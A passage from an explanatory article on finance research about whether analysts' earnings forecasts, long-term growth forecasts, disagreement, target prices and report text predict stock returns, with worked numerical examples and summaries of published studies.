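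The test covers only three and a half years, and most of the first year had passed before MSCI published the measure. The measure also includes recommendations and target prices, so the result doesn't show how well earnings revisions alone would have done. MSCI also has a commercial interest in the signal, having recently launched indexes based on it. The main worldwide index, which never sells short, beat the ordinary index by 2.1% a year from November 2006 to June 2025, but nearly all of that period came before the launch, so the figure is mostly a backtest.

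## Long-term growth forecasts and later disappointment

After analysts revise their forecasts for the current or next fiscal year, share prices tend to drift in the direction of the revision over the following months. By contrast, shares with high long-term growth forecasts (LTG) have on average returned less than others over the following years. Both patterns can hold if people react too little to the implications of news for next year's earnings and too much to its implications for later years.

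### One company's boom and disappointment

A hypothetical company earns $2.00 a share and pays no dividends. Everyone expects its earnings to grow by 8% a year for five years, after which the share will sell for 15 times earnings. Investors require a return of 10% a year, so the share costs $27.37.

The company then reports a surge in orders that justifies a growth forecast of 12% a year. Analysts raise their forecast of next year's earnings from $2.16 to $2.20, although $2.24 would be right. They expect growth of 16% in each of the four years after that. Investors share these forecasts, and the price jumps to $37.10. With correct forecasts it would have been $32.83.

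| | Earnings forecast | Actual earnings | Growth expected after that | Share price | Return over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the news | – | $2.00 | 16% from year 2 | $37.10 | – |
| End of year 1 | $2.20 | $2.24 | 16% | $41.55 | 12.0% |
| End of year 2 | $2.60 | $2.51 | 12% | $39.72 | −4.4% |

In the second year earnings rise by 12%, but the share price falls because investors had priced in 16% growth. After that, forecasts are correct and the share returns 10% a year. An investor who buys after the news and sells a year later earns more than the required 10%, while an investor who holds the share for all five years earns only 7.3% a year.

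The long-term error has a much larger effect on the price. The low forecast for the first year reduces the price by less than 2%, while the four years of excessive growth raise it by 15%. *The Disparity between Long-Term and Short-Term Forecasted Earnings Growth* (Da and Warachka, 2008) gives a more extreme case, in which a share costs 20 times its dividend and investors expect constant growth forever. Raising expected growth by one percentage point then adds about 20% to the price.

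### Returns on high-growth and low-growth shares

La Porta (1996), in *Expectations and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, tested whether analysts' long-term growth (LTG) forecasts are too extreme by measuring the returns from trading against them. Between 1982 and 1991, shares with the lowest LTG forecasts returned about 20 percentage points a year more than those with the highest. La Porta concluded that analysts, and investors who think like them, expect too much of fast-growing companies and too little of struggling ones.

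Bordalo, Gennaioli, La Porta and Shleifer (2019) returned to the question in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* with a much longer sample. They sorted US shares into ten groups by LTG each December from 1981 to 2015. The table compares the groups with the highest and lowest LTG, each of which contained more than 200 companies in an average year.

| | Lowest LTG | Highest LTG |
|---|---|---|
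| Average forecast growth | 4% a year | 38% a year |
| Years since the share was first listed | 27.5 | 6.8 |
| Companies with positive earnings | 88% | 69% |
| Earnings per share at sorting, for each $1 three years earlier | $0.92 | $1.56 |
| Return over the next year | 15% | 3% |

The companies with the highest forecasts had grown quickly before the sorting date, but their growth then slowed, while the earnings of the companies with the lowest forecasts recovered. Analysts then cut the high forecasts, mostly in the first year, and raised the low ones. Three years later they still expected the first group to grow faster, but by a much smaller margin.

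The return gap is large but noisy, with a t-statistic of 2.22, just above the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. The portfolios also give small companies as much weight as large ones.

Exposure to the market does not explain the gap. Shares with high LTG move more with the market and do worse when it falls, so they should earn more. The gap remains statistically significant after controlling for market, size and value factors, but not once Bordalo and colleagues also control for profitability. Replacing profitability with a factor that favours shares with low market exposure has the same effect. However, as Kozak and colleagues argue, a factor can account for a return statistically without representing a risk.

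Using a risk model that includes momentum, Da and Warachka found no risk-adjusted return from buying low-LTG shares and selling high-LTG ones between 1983 and 2006. They did find one when they compared LTG with forecasts for the current year. Within each of eleven industries, they bought companies with low long-term and high short-term growth forecasts and shorted those with the opposite combination. The portfolio earned an alpha of 48 basis points in the first month, which shrank to 22 by the sixth and came to almost 4% a year. Neither forecast predicted returns on its own.

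Da and Warachka think analysts are slow to put news into their long-term growth forecasts (LTG), partly because the average analyst's career lasts about four years and few people will ever check a five-year forecast. A company with high LTG and poor prospects for this year may have an old forecast that analysts haven't cut, even if it was right when they made it. LTG can therefore be too high because analysts raised it too far or because they lowered it too late, and the average return on high-LTG shares doesn't show which.

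### Diagnostic expectations

Bordalo and colleagues explain the forecasts with a model called diagnostic expectations, in which people overweight the outcomes that news has made more likely. Let $p_0$ be an outcome's probability before the news and $p_1$ its correct probability afterwards. In the simplest version of the model, people act as if the probability were

$$p^* = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_1 \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{\theta},$$

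where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one and $\theta$ measures the strength of the bias. With $\theta = 0$, beliefs are correct.

Suppose a young company has a 2% chance of becoming the next Google, and strong earnings raise that chance to 6%. The chance has tripled, so with $\theta = 1$ the formula multiplies 6% by three. It multiplies the 94% chance of an ordinary future by 94/98. After the two results are rescaled to sum to 100%, people believe the chance of another Google is 17%. They are right that the company has become more promising, and they still think success is unlikely, but they exaggerate the change.

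For normally distributed growth with an unchanged variance, the formula shifts the expected value:

$$\text{believed growth} = \text{correct forecast} + \theta \times (\text{correct forecast} - \text{earlier forecast}).$$

For the example company, the earlier forecast was 8% and the correct one is 12%. With $\theta = 1$, people expect $12 + (12 - 8) = 16\%$. Bordalo and colleagues estimate a similar bias, finding that analysts react about twice as strongly to news as they should. They estimated it from earnings and forecasts, without using returns, and the fitted model still predicted the return gap between the extreme groups reasonably well.

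A simpler theory is that analysts mechanically project past growth into the future. Three findings favour the diagnostic model:

- The high-LTG group really does contain an unusual number of future stars, although fewer than analysts expect.
- The return gap is wider among companies with volatile or persistent earnings, where good news says more about the chance of exceptional success.
- Forecasts for the high-LTG group come down even when no bad news arrives. In the formula, the exaggeration comes from recent news, so it fades when the news stops.

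The model implies the same reaction to good and bad news, but the pattern is milder for low-LTG companies. A positive $\theta$ also implies overreaction at every horizon, so it cannot explain why analysts raised the example company's next-year forecast too little. Bordalo and colleagues do find some underreaction in short-term forecasts, and explaining this requires a second mechanism, such as sticky expectations.

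### LTG and the whole market

If investors are too optimistic about many companies at once, the whole market should become overpriced. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2024) test this in *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles*. They average the median LTG for each S&P 500 company, weighting companies by market value. They then use this average to predict the market's return over the next one, three and five years from each month between December 1981 and December 2015.

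| Horizon | Coefficient on LTG | R² using LTG | R² using forecast growth for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | −0.24 | 9% | 0% |
| Three years | −0.40 | 24% | 0% |
| Five years | −0.43 | 25% | 3% |

Both variables are in standard deviations, so an LTG one standard deviation above average went with a five-year return 0.43 standard deviations below average.

The paper's model extends diagnostic expectations so that optimism can outlast the news that caused it. Let $g_{t+s}$ be dividend growth $s$ years ahead, $E_t$ the correct forecast and $\tilde E_t$ what investors believe:

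$$\tilde E_t(g_{t+s}) = E_t(g_{t+s}) + \mu^{s-1}\varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t = \rho\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \theta n_t .$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the excess optimism about next year's growth and $n_t$ is the latest news, measured by how much it changes the correct forecast. A share $\mu$ of growth carries over from each year to the next, and a share $\rho$ of old optimism survives. If investors always require the return $r$, the return they can actually expect is

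$$r - \frac{1-\alpha\rho}{1-\alpha\mu}\,\varepsilon_t ,$$

with $\alpha$ a constant of about 0.98 that depends on the average ratio of prices to dividends. For example, if $\mu = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.6$, two points of excess optimism about growth cut next year's expected return by 3.8 points. The reduction is larger than the error because investors carry part of the error into their forecasts for later years, and all of those forecasts affect the price.

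In the model, whatever predicts disappointing earnings should also predict low returns. Bordalo and colleagues therefore use the same two variables to predict both: the change in LTG over the past year and its level a year ago. These variables explain 25% of the variation in errors in the five-year growth forecast and 31% of the variation in five-year returns. After LTG had risen, growth tended to fall short of the forecast. A one-standard-deviation increase in either variable was associated with five-year returns that were lower by 19 to 25 months' worth of average returns.

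The overreaction is notable because these are consensus forecasts, which private information can make look too slow even if each analyst overreacts.

Forecast errors may also explain the market's well-known tendency to do badly after prices have been high relative to dividends. Bordalo and colleagues removed from returns the part that moved with revisions and errors in long-term growth forecasts (LTG) over the same period. For five-year returns, the coefficient on the price-dividend ratio then shrank from −0.82 to −0.17, but for one-year returns it shrank only from −0.37 to −0.30. On this evidence, high prices are followed by low returns over several years largely because forecasters are about to be disappointed. This interpretation fails if analysts simply infer their growth forecasts from share prices, but Bordalo and colleagues reply that LTG predicts returns even when they hold price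 ratios constant.

The main weakness is the small amount of independent evidence. The five-year regression uses 409 monthly observations, but these overlap and cover fewer than eight separate five-year periods, two of which include the internet bubble and the financial crisis. Bordalo and colleagues correct their standard errors for the overlap, but the sample still contains few bubbles.

They also repeated the test on individual companies, comparing each company with others in the same year and with its own average. Rising and high LTG again preceded disappointing earnings and low returns. The link between predictable errors and returns remained when they left out 1998–2002 and 2007–09. But LTG explains only about 1% of the variation in individual companies' five-year returns. Comparing each company with its own average also introduces look-ahead bias, because that average covers the whole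 period.

### Why Iachan and Riva find so little

In *Subjective beliefs, disagreement, and market return predictability*, Iachan and Riva (2024) reach a much less favourable conclusion with nearly the same LTG series. They use data from December 1981 to December 2022 and add two predictors. One is disagreement, the spread of analysts' LTG forecasts for the same company. The other is the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), which divides share prices by the ten-year average of inflation-adjusted earnings.

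| Predicting five-year market returns | Bordalo and colleagues (2024) | Iachan and Riva |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the forecasts | 1981–2015 | 1981–2017 |
| Coefficient on LTG alone | −0.43 | −0.45 |
| R² with LTG alone | 25% | 18% |
| Coefficient on LTG with a price ratio added | −0.24 (price-dividend), −0.47 (price-earnings) | 0.02 (CAPE) |
| Out-of-sample R² with LTG alone | not tested | −22% |

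The extra years make only a modest difference. LTG alone still predicts five-year returns in the longer sample, but its three-year coefficient is no longer statistically significant.

The choice of price ratio matters much more. Bordalo and colleagues control for the ordinary price-earnings ratio, which uses current earnings and can therefore rise in a crisis even as prices fall. Suppose an index stands at 100 with normal earnings of 5, a ratio of 20. In a crash the index falls to 60 and earnings temporarily fall to 1. The ordinary ratio rises to 60, so shares look three times as expensive although they have become cheaper. CAPE, which uses average earnings over ten years, falls to 12 if that average is still about 5. The ordinary ratio did spike during the financial crisis. By itself it explains only 7% of the variation in five-year returns, so it left most of the variation for LTG to explain.

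The price-dividend ratio is a tougher control, and with it the two papers' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. In Bordalo and colleagues' regressions, the ratio alone explains 48% of the variation in five-year returns, and adding LTG raises this to 52%. Iachan and Riva find that LTG adds nothing once they include CAPE. In both papers, then, prices already reflect most of the information in LTG about later market returns.

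Bordalo and colleagues argue that share prices contain investors' beliefs, while LTG measures those beliefs with noise. LTG could therefore lose its predictive power once prices are added to the regression, even if beliefs caused all of the predictability. Iachan and Riva reply that CAPE is more than a stand-in for LTG and disagreement, because those two measures together explain less than half of its variation and CAPE predicts returns better than either. This shows that CAPE contains something the survey measures lack, but not whether it is a changing reward for risk or beliefs that analysts' forecasts fail to capture. In either case, LTG is far from a sufficient statistic for market returns.

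The out-of-sample test asks a more practical question: could an investor have used the relationship at the time? Iachan and Riva re-estimate their regressions every month with only the data available by then, and compare the resulting predictions $\hat R_t$ with the historical average return $\bar R_t$:

$$R^2_{\text{OOS}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (R_t - \hat R_t)^2}{\sum_t (R_t - \bar R_t)^2}.$$

A negative figure means the investor would have done better by predicting the average. The results below are for returns realised from July 2007 onwards.

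| Predictor | Six months | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 4% | 8% | 12% | 36% |
| LTG | 1% | 4% | −51% | −22% |
| LTG and CAPE | 3% | 6% | −17% | 21% |
| Disagreement | −9% | −32% | −151% | −92% |

Out of sample, long-term growth forecasts (LTG) help slightly to predict returns at short horizons but fail at long ones, where their in-sample results were strongest. They fail because the relationship used to have the opposite sign. LTG and share prices rose together through the 1990s, so an investor who ran the regression with data up to 2003 would have found that high LTG predicts high returns. The coefficient turned negative only after the losses from the internet bubble entered the data. Long-horizon regressions run before then produced predictions that were far too optimistic.

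This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to time the market with LTG. It is less informative about whether investors overreact, since the first large bubble in a dataset will surprise any method that learns only from past data. Iachan and Riva also don't test whether LTG predicts its own errors, which is the more direct evidence of overreaction. They acknowledge that four decades is a short sample for slow-moving variables and suggest that comparisons between companies could help.

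### What forecasts explain about groups of shares

LTG for the whole market also seems to affect the gap in returns between low-LTG and high-LTG shares. In the 2024 paper by Bordalo and colleagues, low-LTG shares beat high-LTG shares by 5.5% a year on average over five years. When the market's LTG a year earlier had been 15.5% instead of its average of 12.2%, the estimated gap was 23.5% a year. The regression also includes the market's return over the same five years, which nobody knows in advance, so it explains past returns rather than forecasting them. The result fits the idea that optimism about the whole economy is concentrated in fashionable companies.

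Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2025) go further and argue in *Finance without exotic risk* that analysts' mistakes account for most of the well-known return gaps between groups of shares. They calculate what each share would cost if its price depended only on analysts' forecasts, using the same discount rate (10.72% a year) and the same growth rate in the distant future for every company. The return on this hypothetical price is the "expectations-based return". It is high when earnings beat the forecasts or analysts raise their forecasts, and differences in risk cannot affect it.

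They then compare actual gaps with expectations-based ones:

$$\text{actual return gap} = a + b \times \text{expectations-based gap} + \text{error}.$$

The constant $a$ measures the extra return that investors require on one group. If forecasts are rational, the expectations-based gap averages zero, so $a$ equals the whole average gap in returns. If predictable surprises cause the gap in returns, $a$ should be close to zero.

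The next table shows one-year results for 1981 to 2023. Value shares have low prices relative to the company's book value, and growth shares have high ones.

| Higher-return group minus lower-return group | Actual gap | Expectations-based gap | Constant $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value minus growth | 4.1% | 4.5% | −0.6% |
| Slow-investing minus fast-investing companies | 5.2% | 7.8% | −1.2% |
| Small minus large companies | 3.4% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
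| Profitable minus unprofitable companies | 1.7% | −4.9% | 4.1% |
| Past winners minus past losers | 0.3% | 20.6% | −15.0% |

The first three constants are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Value shares did better than growth shares because growth companies disappointed analysts more, and Bordalo and colleagues find that this leaves almost nothing for risk to explain. The result is weaker at a one-month horizon, where the constant for value minus growth is 0.32% a month, about 70% of the actual gap, although only marginally significant.

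Profitability is an exception. Analysts' forecasts imply that unprofitable companies should have had higher stock returns than profitable ones, but the opposite happened. Accounting for the forecasts therefore makes the unexplained difference in returns larger.

The constant for past winners and losers probably arises because prices had already risen or fallen, and analysts spent the next year catching up. The expectations-based return then records news that investors had priced in long before. This is more likely than the literal reading, that investors accept 15 points less a year on winners because they consider them safer. The problem is wider than this one result, because the constant picks up differences between analysts' and investors' beliefs as well as rewards for risk. The near-zero constant for value shares might likewise combine a real risk premium with an offsetting difference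 in beliefs.

A second test allows the returns that investors require to change over time. Bordalo and colleagues predict the gap in returns between value and growth shares from the two groups' price-dividend ratios and growth forecasts. If forecasts are rational, higher expected growth at unchanged prices means that investors require a higher return, so higher growth forecasts should predict higher returns. Short-term forecasts do, but long-term growth forecasts (LTG) predict lower returns, which is inconsistent with rational forecasts. At one year, both the level of LTG and its recent change have negative coefficients, though the level is only marginally significant. Without the price-dividend ratio, the level of LTG is significant at every horizon.

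The opposite signs match the example company, whose analysts' forecasts were too low for the first year and too high for the next four. Together with the price-dividend ratio, the forecasts explain 18% of the variation in the one-year gap and 69% in the five-year gap. The ratio alone explains 3% and 5%. But the five-year regression has eight predictors and the data cover only about seven separate five-year periods, so much of that 69% could be chance. Bordalo and colleagues do not report an out-of-sample test like the one that LTG failed for the whole market.

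## What the average leaves out: disagreement, target prices and written reports

If the average earnings forecast were a sufficient statistic for returns, nothing else that analysts publish could improve a prediction based on it. A simple test uses both the consensus $C$ and some other information $Z$ to predict a share's return $R$:

$$R = a + bC + dZ + e.$$

If the consensus is sufficient and the relationship is linear, $d$ is zero for any $Z$. $Z$ could be the differences between analysts' forecasts, their target prices or the text of their reports. Few published studies run exactly this test, so it matters what each study holds constant.

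### Two companies with the same consensus

Diether, Malloy and Scherbina (2001), in *Differences of Opinion and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, measure forecast dispersion as

$$\text{dispersion} = \frac{s}{|c|},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of analysts' earnings forecasts for the current fiscal year and $c$ is their mean. Here are two invented companies with the same mean:

| | Forecasts of earnings per share | Mean | Standard deviation | Dispersion |
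|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | $1.90, $1.95, $2.00, $2.05, $2.10 | $2.00 | $0.08 | 0.04 |
| Company B | $1.20, $1.60, $2.00, $2.40, $2.80 | $2.00 | $0.63 | 0.32 |

For each month from 1983 to 2000, Diether and colleagues sorted US shares into five groups by dispersion and measured their returns over the next month. The lowest-dispersion group returned an average of 1.48% a month and the highest-dispersion group returned 0.69%, a gap of about 9.5% a year. High-dispersion shares also moved more with the market, so a standard risk model predicts higher returns for them. Their alpha was −0.58% a month relative to a model with market, size and value factors.

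The gap was 1.37% a month among the smallest companies but only a statistically insignificant 0.29% among the largest. It also shrank from 1.16% a month in 1983–91 to an insignificant 0.41% in 1992–2000, although it remained large among the smallest companies.

Diether and colleagues come close to the test of sufficiency when they regress returns on both the mean and the standard deviation of forecasts, along with company size, value and past returns. A larger standard deviation predicted lower returns, while the mean had no significant effect. However, the mean is a weak control because it is measured in dollars per share, and a $2 forecast is high for a $20 share but low for a $200 one.

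### Miller's argument about short selling

In 1977 Edward Miller argued that disagreement raises prices when pessimists cannot easily sell short. Optimists buy the share while pessimists can only stay away, so the price mainly reflects the optimists' opinion.

The two-investor market from earlier illustrates this. The payoff still has a standard deviation of $20 and there are still 50 shares, but both investors now have a risk tolerance of $2,000. The true mean payoff is $100, and the investors' forecasts also average $100.

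| Optimist's and pessimist's forecasts | Price with short selling | Price without short selling | Average gain without short selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $102 and $98 | $95 | $95 | $5 |
| $110 and $90 | $95 | $100 | $0 |
| $120 and $80 | $95 | $110 | −$10 |

In the first row both investors want to own shares, so a ban on short selling changes nothing. In the other two rows the pessimist wants to sell short. If a ban prevents this, the optimist has to hold all 50 shares, and the price rises to $10 below the optimist's forecast. Someone who knew only the consensus of $100 would predict the same gain in every row.

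The argument assumes that optimists do not consider why nobody else is buying. Diamond and Verrecchia showed in 1987 that prices stay unbiased if a rational dealer sets them and accounts for the pessimists who cannot trade. Even without limits on short selling, disagreement can affect prices through the correction that Jouini and Napp derive.

Some of the evidence fits Miller's argument. The gap is widest among small companies, whose shares are usually harder to sell short. About two-thirds of it comes from high-dispersion shares earning less than the middle group, as one would expect if disagreement makes shares too expensive. Diether and colleagues also cite Scherbina's finding that, among smaller companies, 11% to 33% of the gap arises in the three days around earnings announcements, when some of the disagreement ends. But Scherbina also found a gap of 0.48% a month among S&P 500 companies,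 whose shares are cheap to sell short, although that estimate is only marginally significant.

The tendency of pessimistic analysts to stop covering a company could produce the same pattern. Diether and colleagues show that it raises the published average by more when analysts disagree more. Suppose analysts' opinions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and those more than $k$ standard deviations below the mean publish nothing. The published mean is then too high by

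$$\sigma\,\frac{\phi(k)}{\Phi(k)},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. With $k = 1$ the bias is $0.29\sigma$. That is about 2 cents if opinions have a standard deviation of 8 cents, and 18 cents if they have one of 63 cents. In data on quarterly forecasts, a standard deviation 10 cents larger went with forecasts that were about 7 cents more optimistic.

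If investors simply adopt the published average, dispersion in analysts' forecasts will predict low returns even where short selling is easy. The consensus would then measure investors' beliefs perfectly, but it would not be enough to predict returns, because dispersion indicates how wrong those beliefs are likely to be.

### Dispersion as uncertainty

Johnson (2004), in *Forecast Dispersion and the Cross Section of Expected Returns*, explains the low returns on stocks with high forecast dispersion without assuming that investors make mistakes. In this account, dispersion measures uncertainty about a company's value, and that uncertainty makes the shares of a company with debt behave more like an option.

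Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and a company's assets will be worth $120 in a boom and $90 in a slump. The company owes $80, so shareholders will get $40 or $10. Because investors especially dislike losses in slumps, they price the shares as if a slump had a 60% chance. The shares then cost $0.4 \times 40 + 0.6 \times 10 = 22$ dollars and pay $25 on average, an expected return of 13.6%.

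Now suppose the assets could also turn out to be worth $30 more or $30 less, for reasons unrelated to the economy. Shareholders keep the extra gains, but their shares cannot be worth less than zero. Their average payoff is still $40 in a boom, but it rises to $20 in a slump. The shares now cost $28 and pay $30 on average, so the expected return falls to 7.1%, although the average estimate of the assets' value has not changed. If the company had no debt, the extra uncertainty would not affect the expected return. Johnson found that the link between dispersion and low returns was stronger at companies with more debt, as this example predicts.

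Diether and colleagues rejected risk as an explanation because riskier shares should earn more. That reasoning is incomplete because, as Johnson argued, uncertainty about one company can lower the return that investors rationally expect on its shares. The two explanations differ on whether anyone is mistaken, but in both the spread of forecasts contains information about returns that the mean does not.

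### A cleaner measure of disagreement

Part of the apparent effect of disagreement may come from the denominator of the ratio used to measure it, the absolute mean forecast. Cen, Wei and Yang (2015), in *Disagreement, Underreaction, and Stock Returns*, repeated the tests with data for 1983 to 2009. Among small companies with similar standard deviations, sorting by the absolute mean forecast produced a return gap of 0.80% a month, compared with 0.55% when sorting by the standard deviation among small companies with similar means. For mid-sized companies, nearly all of the ratio's predictive power came from the mean.

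So some of the evidence that seemed to count against the consensus was information in the consensus. Cen and colleagues avoid the problem by using the change in the logarithm of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation doubles from 8 to 16 cents, the measure is $\ln 2 = 0.69$, regardless of the company's earnings or number of shares. Among the smallest fifth of companies, this measure still produced a gap of 0.64% a month.

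Disagreement predicted returns only when the mean forecast had fallen. Cen and colleagues think this is because prices fall too little after bad news, so more investors want to sell short and limits on short selling matter more. This evidence suggests that disagreement helps predict returns beyond what the consensus does, but mostly for small companies with worsening prospects.

### Disagreement about the whole market

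Miller's argument also applies to the market as a whole. Yu (2010), in *Disagreement and Return Predictability of Stock Portfolios*, measures disagreement by taking the standard deviation of analysts' long-term growth forecasts for each company and averaging it across companies, weighted by market value. Between 1981 and 2005, an increase of one standard deviation in this measure was followed by a market return 6.6 percentage points lower over the next year. The relationship was about as strong when Yu held constant the average growth forecast and the price-earnings ratio, and the average forecast had almost no effect.

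This is direct evidence that LTG is not sufficient, at least within the sample. But market-wide disagreement changes slowly, with half of any shock remaining after about a year, so 24 years of data contain few separate episodes. Disagreement also did worse than the other predictors in Iachan and Riva's out-of-sample test.

David and Farhat (2026), in *When Is the Price of Analysts’ Disagreement Risk Positive?*, find that the effect of disagreement on returns can change sign. They estimate how sensitive each share is to market-wide disagreement and compare the returns of more and less sensitive shares. Between 1981 and 2016, the more sensitive shares earned less in months of low disagreement and more in months of high disagreement. Over the full sample, the average effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

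Most months of low disagreement came before 2000 and most months of high disagreement after, so the difference in returns between them may reflect the period as much as the level of disagreement. David and Farhat also applied the original thresholds to the months from October 2016 to the end of 2021. Disagreement was high in 43 of those 63 months, and the more sensitive shares again earned more in those 43. This supports the pattern found for high disagreement, but cannot show whether low disagreement would still have the opposite effect.

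### The shape of disagreement

Forecasts can differ in ways that even the mean and standard deviation together don't show. *Belief Skewness in the Stock Market* (Beddock and Karehnke, 2025) compares three imaginary economies with 100 investors each. The table shows how far each group's forecast of earnings growth is from the truth.

| | Optimists | Pessimists | Mean error | Standard deviation | Skewness |
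|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy 1 | 50 investors, +3 points | 50 investors, −3 points | 0 | 3 points | 0 |
| Economy 2 | 20 investors, +6 points | 80 investors, −1.5 points | 0 | 3 points | 1.5 |
| Economy 3 | 80 investors, +1.5 points | 20 investors, −6 points | 0 | 3 points | −1.5 |

Skewness measures how lopsided opinions are, and it is positive when a few people are far more optimistic than the rest. In Beddock and Karehnke's model, positive skewness raises the share price and usually lowers later returns. In data on analysts' forecasts, annual market returns were about 3 to 4 percentage points lower when skewness was one standard deviation higher, holding average bias and dispersion constant. The relationship reversed when analysts were very optimistic on average, as the model predicts.

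A gap between the mean and the median is a rough sign of skewness. The mean forecast is exactly right in both Economy 2 and Economy 3, but the median is 1.5 points too low in Economy 2 and 1.5 points too high in Economy 3. A researcher who has only the mean or only the median cannot detect this gap.

### What target prices imply

A target price translates an analyst's view of a company directly into an expected return. On 9 May 2019, FedEx shares cost $178.78 and Yahoo Finance showed a mean target price of $208.48. The implied return over the next year, leaving out dividends, was

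$$\frac{208.48 - 178.78}{178.78} = 16.6\%.$$

MSN Money showed a target of $201.00, apparently the median, which implied only 12.4%.

*Consensus Analyst Target Prices* (Palley, Steffen and Zhang, 2019) examines US shares with at least four target prices between 1999 and 2018. The target prices implied an average return of 21.7%, while the average actual return was 9.3%. They also failed to rank shares usefully, as they could have done if analysts had been equally optimistic about every company. The tenth of shares with the highest implied returns, averaging 82%, went on to return 4.6%, about 5 percentage points less than the tenth with the lowest.

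Ranking shares by implied return predicted their actual returns when analysts agreed. Palley and colleagues sorted shares first by the standard deviation of their target prices, relative to the share price, and then by implied return. The table shows actual returns over the following year.

| Dispersion of target prices | Lowest implied returns | Highest implied returns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
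| Lowest tenth | 9.12% | 11.53% | 2.41 points |
| Highest tenth | 9.36% | −0.15% | −9.51 points |

Old target prices explain part of the reversal. Suppose five analysts have a target of $120 for a share that costs $100. The company then reports bad news, and the price falls to $60. Three analysts cut their targets to $70, but two have not yet responded and still have targets of $120. The mean target is now $90, which implies a return of 50%, and the standard deviation of the targets is 46% of the share price. If all five had cut their targets to $70, the implied return would be 17% and the standard deviation would be zero. The high implied return therefore comes from the two old targets.

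Analysts updated their target prices 2.8 times a year on average, compared with 3.8 times for annual earnings forecasts. The published version of the study, *The Effect of Dispersion on the Informativeness of Consensus Analyst Target Prices* (Palley, Steffen and Zhang, 2025), attributes the stale targets to analysts' incentives after bad news. Staleness does not fully explain the pattern, which weakened but remained significant in the 2019 draft when the analysis used only target prices from the current and previous month. In that draft, the pattern was also limited to shares that few institutions owned and to shares with many short sellers, which fits Miller's argument.

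Target prices also predicted errors in the consensus earnings forecast. Higher implied returns preceded better earnings relative to forecasts when analysts agreed on the target price, and worse earnings relative to forecasts when they disagreed. Target prices and their spread therefore contain information about earnings that the average earnings forecast leaves out.

### Information and bias in target prices

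In *Stock Price Reactions to the Information and Bias in Analyst-Expected Returns*, Loudis (2024) splits the returns implied by target prices into an informative part and a biased part. Prices respond to both. They continue to drift in the same direction for up to 12 months after responding to the information, while the response to the bias reverses after about three months. Investors therefore underreact to analysts' information and overreact to their optimism.

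Share prices respond much more to the information in target prices than to the bias. In *Expectations in the Cross Section* (2019), an earlier version of the work, an increase of one standard deviation in the information was associated with a return 5 percentage points higher in the month of the announcement, compared with 1 point for bias. Investors seem to recognise most of the bias, so an uncorrected average of target prices would overstate their optimism. It would also predict returns poorly, because two shares with the same implied return can have very different amounts of information behind them.

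Analysts also seem to neglect public information that predicts returns. *Analysts and Anomalies* (Engelberg, McLean and Pontiff, 2020) compares target prices and recommendations with more than a hundred anomalies, patterns in returns that standard models do not explain. For example, companies that issue many new shares tend to have low returns afterwards. Target prices implied higher returns for shares that should do badly, based on the anomalies, than for shares that should do well. Bouchaud and colleagues had found the same kind of mistake for profitable companies.

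The anomalies also predicted how analysts would later revise their target prices, which suggests that analysts absorb this information slowly. Adding the anomalies to a prediction based on target prices should therefore improve it. Investors who follow the analysts may help the mispricing persist. In that case, target prices would reflect some investors' beliefs and still point in the wrong direction.

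### Returns predicted from the text of reports

An analyst's report contains many pages of argument that the published figures leave out. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (Lv, 2025) tests whether that text predicts returns, using about 1.2 million reports on S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2023.

Lv first uses LLaMA3-8B, a language model, to turn each report into a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. A ridge regression then learns which combinations of these numbers preceded high returns. With $y_i$ for the list that represents report $i$ and $R_i$ for the share's return over the next 12 months, it chooses weights $\beta$ to minimise

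$$\sum_i (R_i - \beta_0 - \beta' y_i)^2 + \theta \sum_{k=1}^{4096} \beta_k^2 .$$

The second term is the regularisation penalty, and $\theta$ sets its strength. Lv trains the regression on the first five years and tests it from 2005 onwards, adding past data to the training set as time goes on.

Each month, Lv averages the predictions from the past year's reports on each company. The portfolio buys the tenth of shares with the highest averages and shorts the tenth with the lowest, weighting shares by market value. It earned 1.04% a month between January 2005 and June 2024, with an alpha of 0.68% a month in a six-factor model that includes momentum. Most of the alpha came from the shares with the best predictions, and the portfolio lost heavily in the financial crisis, so some of the return could be a reward for a risk that the six factors miss.

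The text of analysts' reports seems to add information to the figures they publish. Lv predicted 12-month returns from the text together with the same analyst's revisions of the earnings forecast, target price and recommendation, and only the text was statistically significant. These revisions are changes in one analyst's figures, so the regression doesn't directly test whether the text adds to the average forecast. In a broader comparison, Lv added the text portfolio to a combination of 18 known signals based on analysts, including forecast earnings and revisions, and the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.48 to 0.90.

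The predictions rank shares better than they forecast the size of returns. For the tenth of reports with the lowest predictions, the average predicted return was −19% and the actual return was 12%. For the highest tenth, the figures were 43% and 17%.

Many of the reports with the highest predictions had a gloomy tone and came with a downgrade. One described the shares as "an attractive long-term investment" but warned of more bad earnings news. The return gap between the highest and lowest predictions was 7.5% after relatively weak earnings news and 4.3% after stronger news. Lv concludes that analysts and investors overreact to short-term setbacks, even when the analysts' text describes good long-term prospects. If so, the published figures don't fully capture even what the analysts believe.

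Lv also estimates how much each topic contributes to the portfolio's performance, by averaging the change from adding it to every possible combination of the other topics. Discussion of strategy, growth prospects and valuation makes up 15% of sentences but accounts for 41% of the portfolio's Sharpe ratio. Financial analysis makes up 37% of sentences and accounts for 16%.

By contrast, Lv (2024), in *The Value of Information from Sell-side Analysts*, found that the text explained more than 10% of the out-of-sample variation in price changes at the time of publication, and that analysis of income statements accounted for more than half of this. Investors apparently absorb the accounting analysis faster than the strategic discussion.

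### Whether the language model already knew the outcomes

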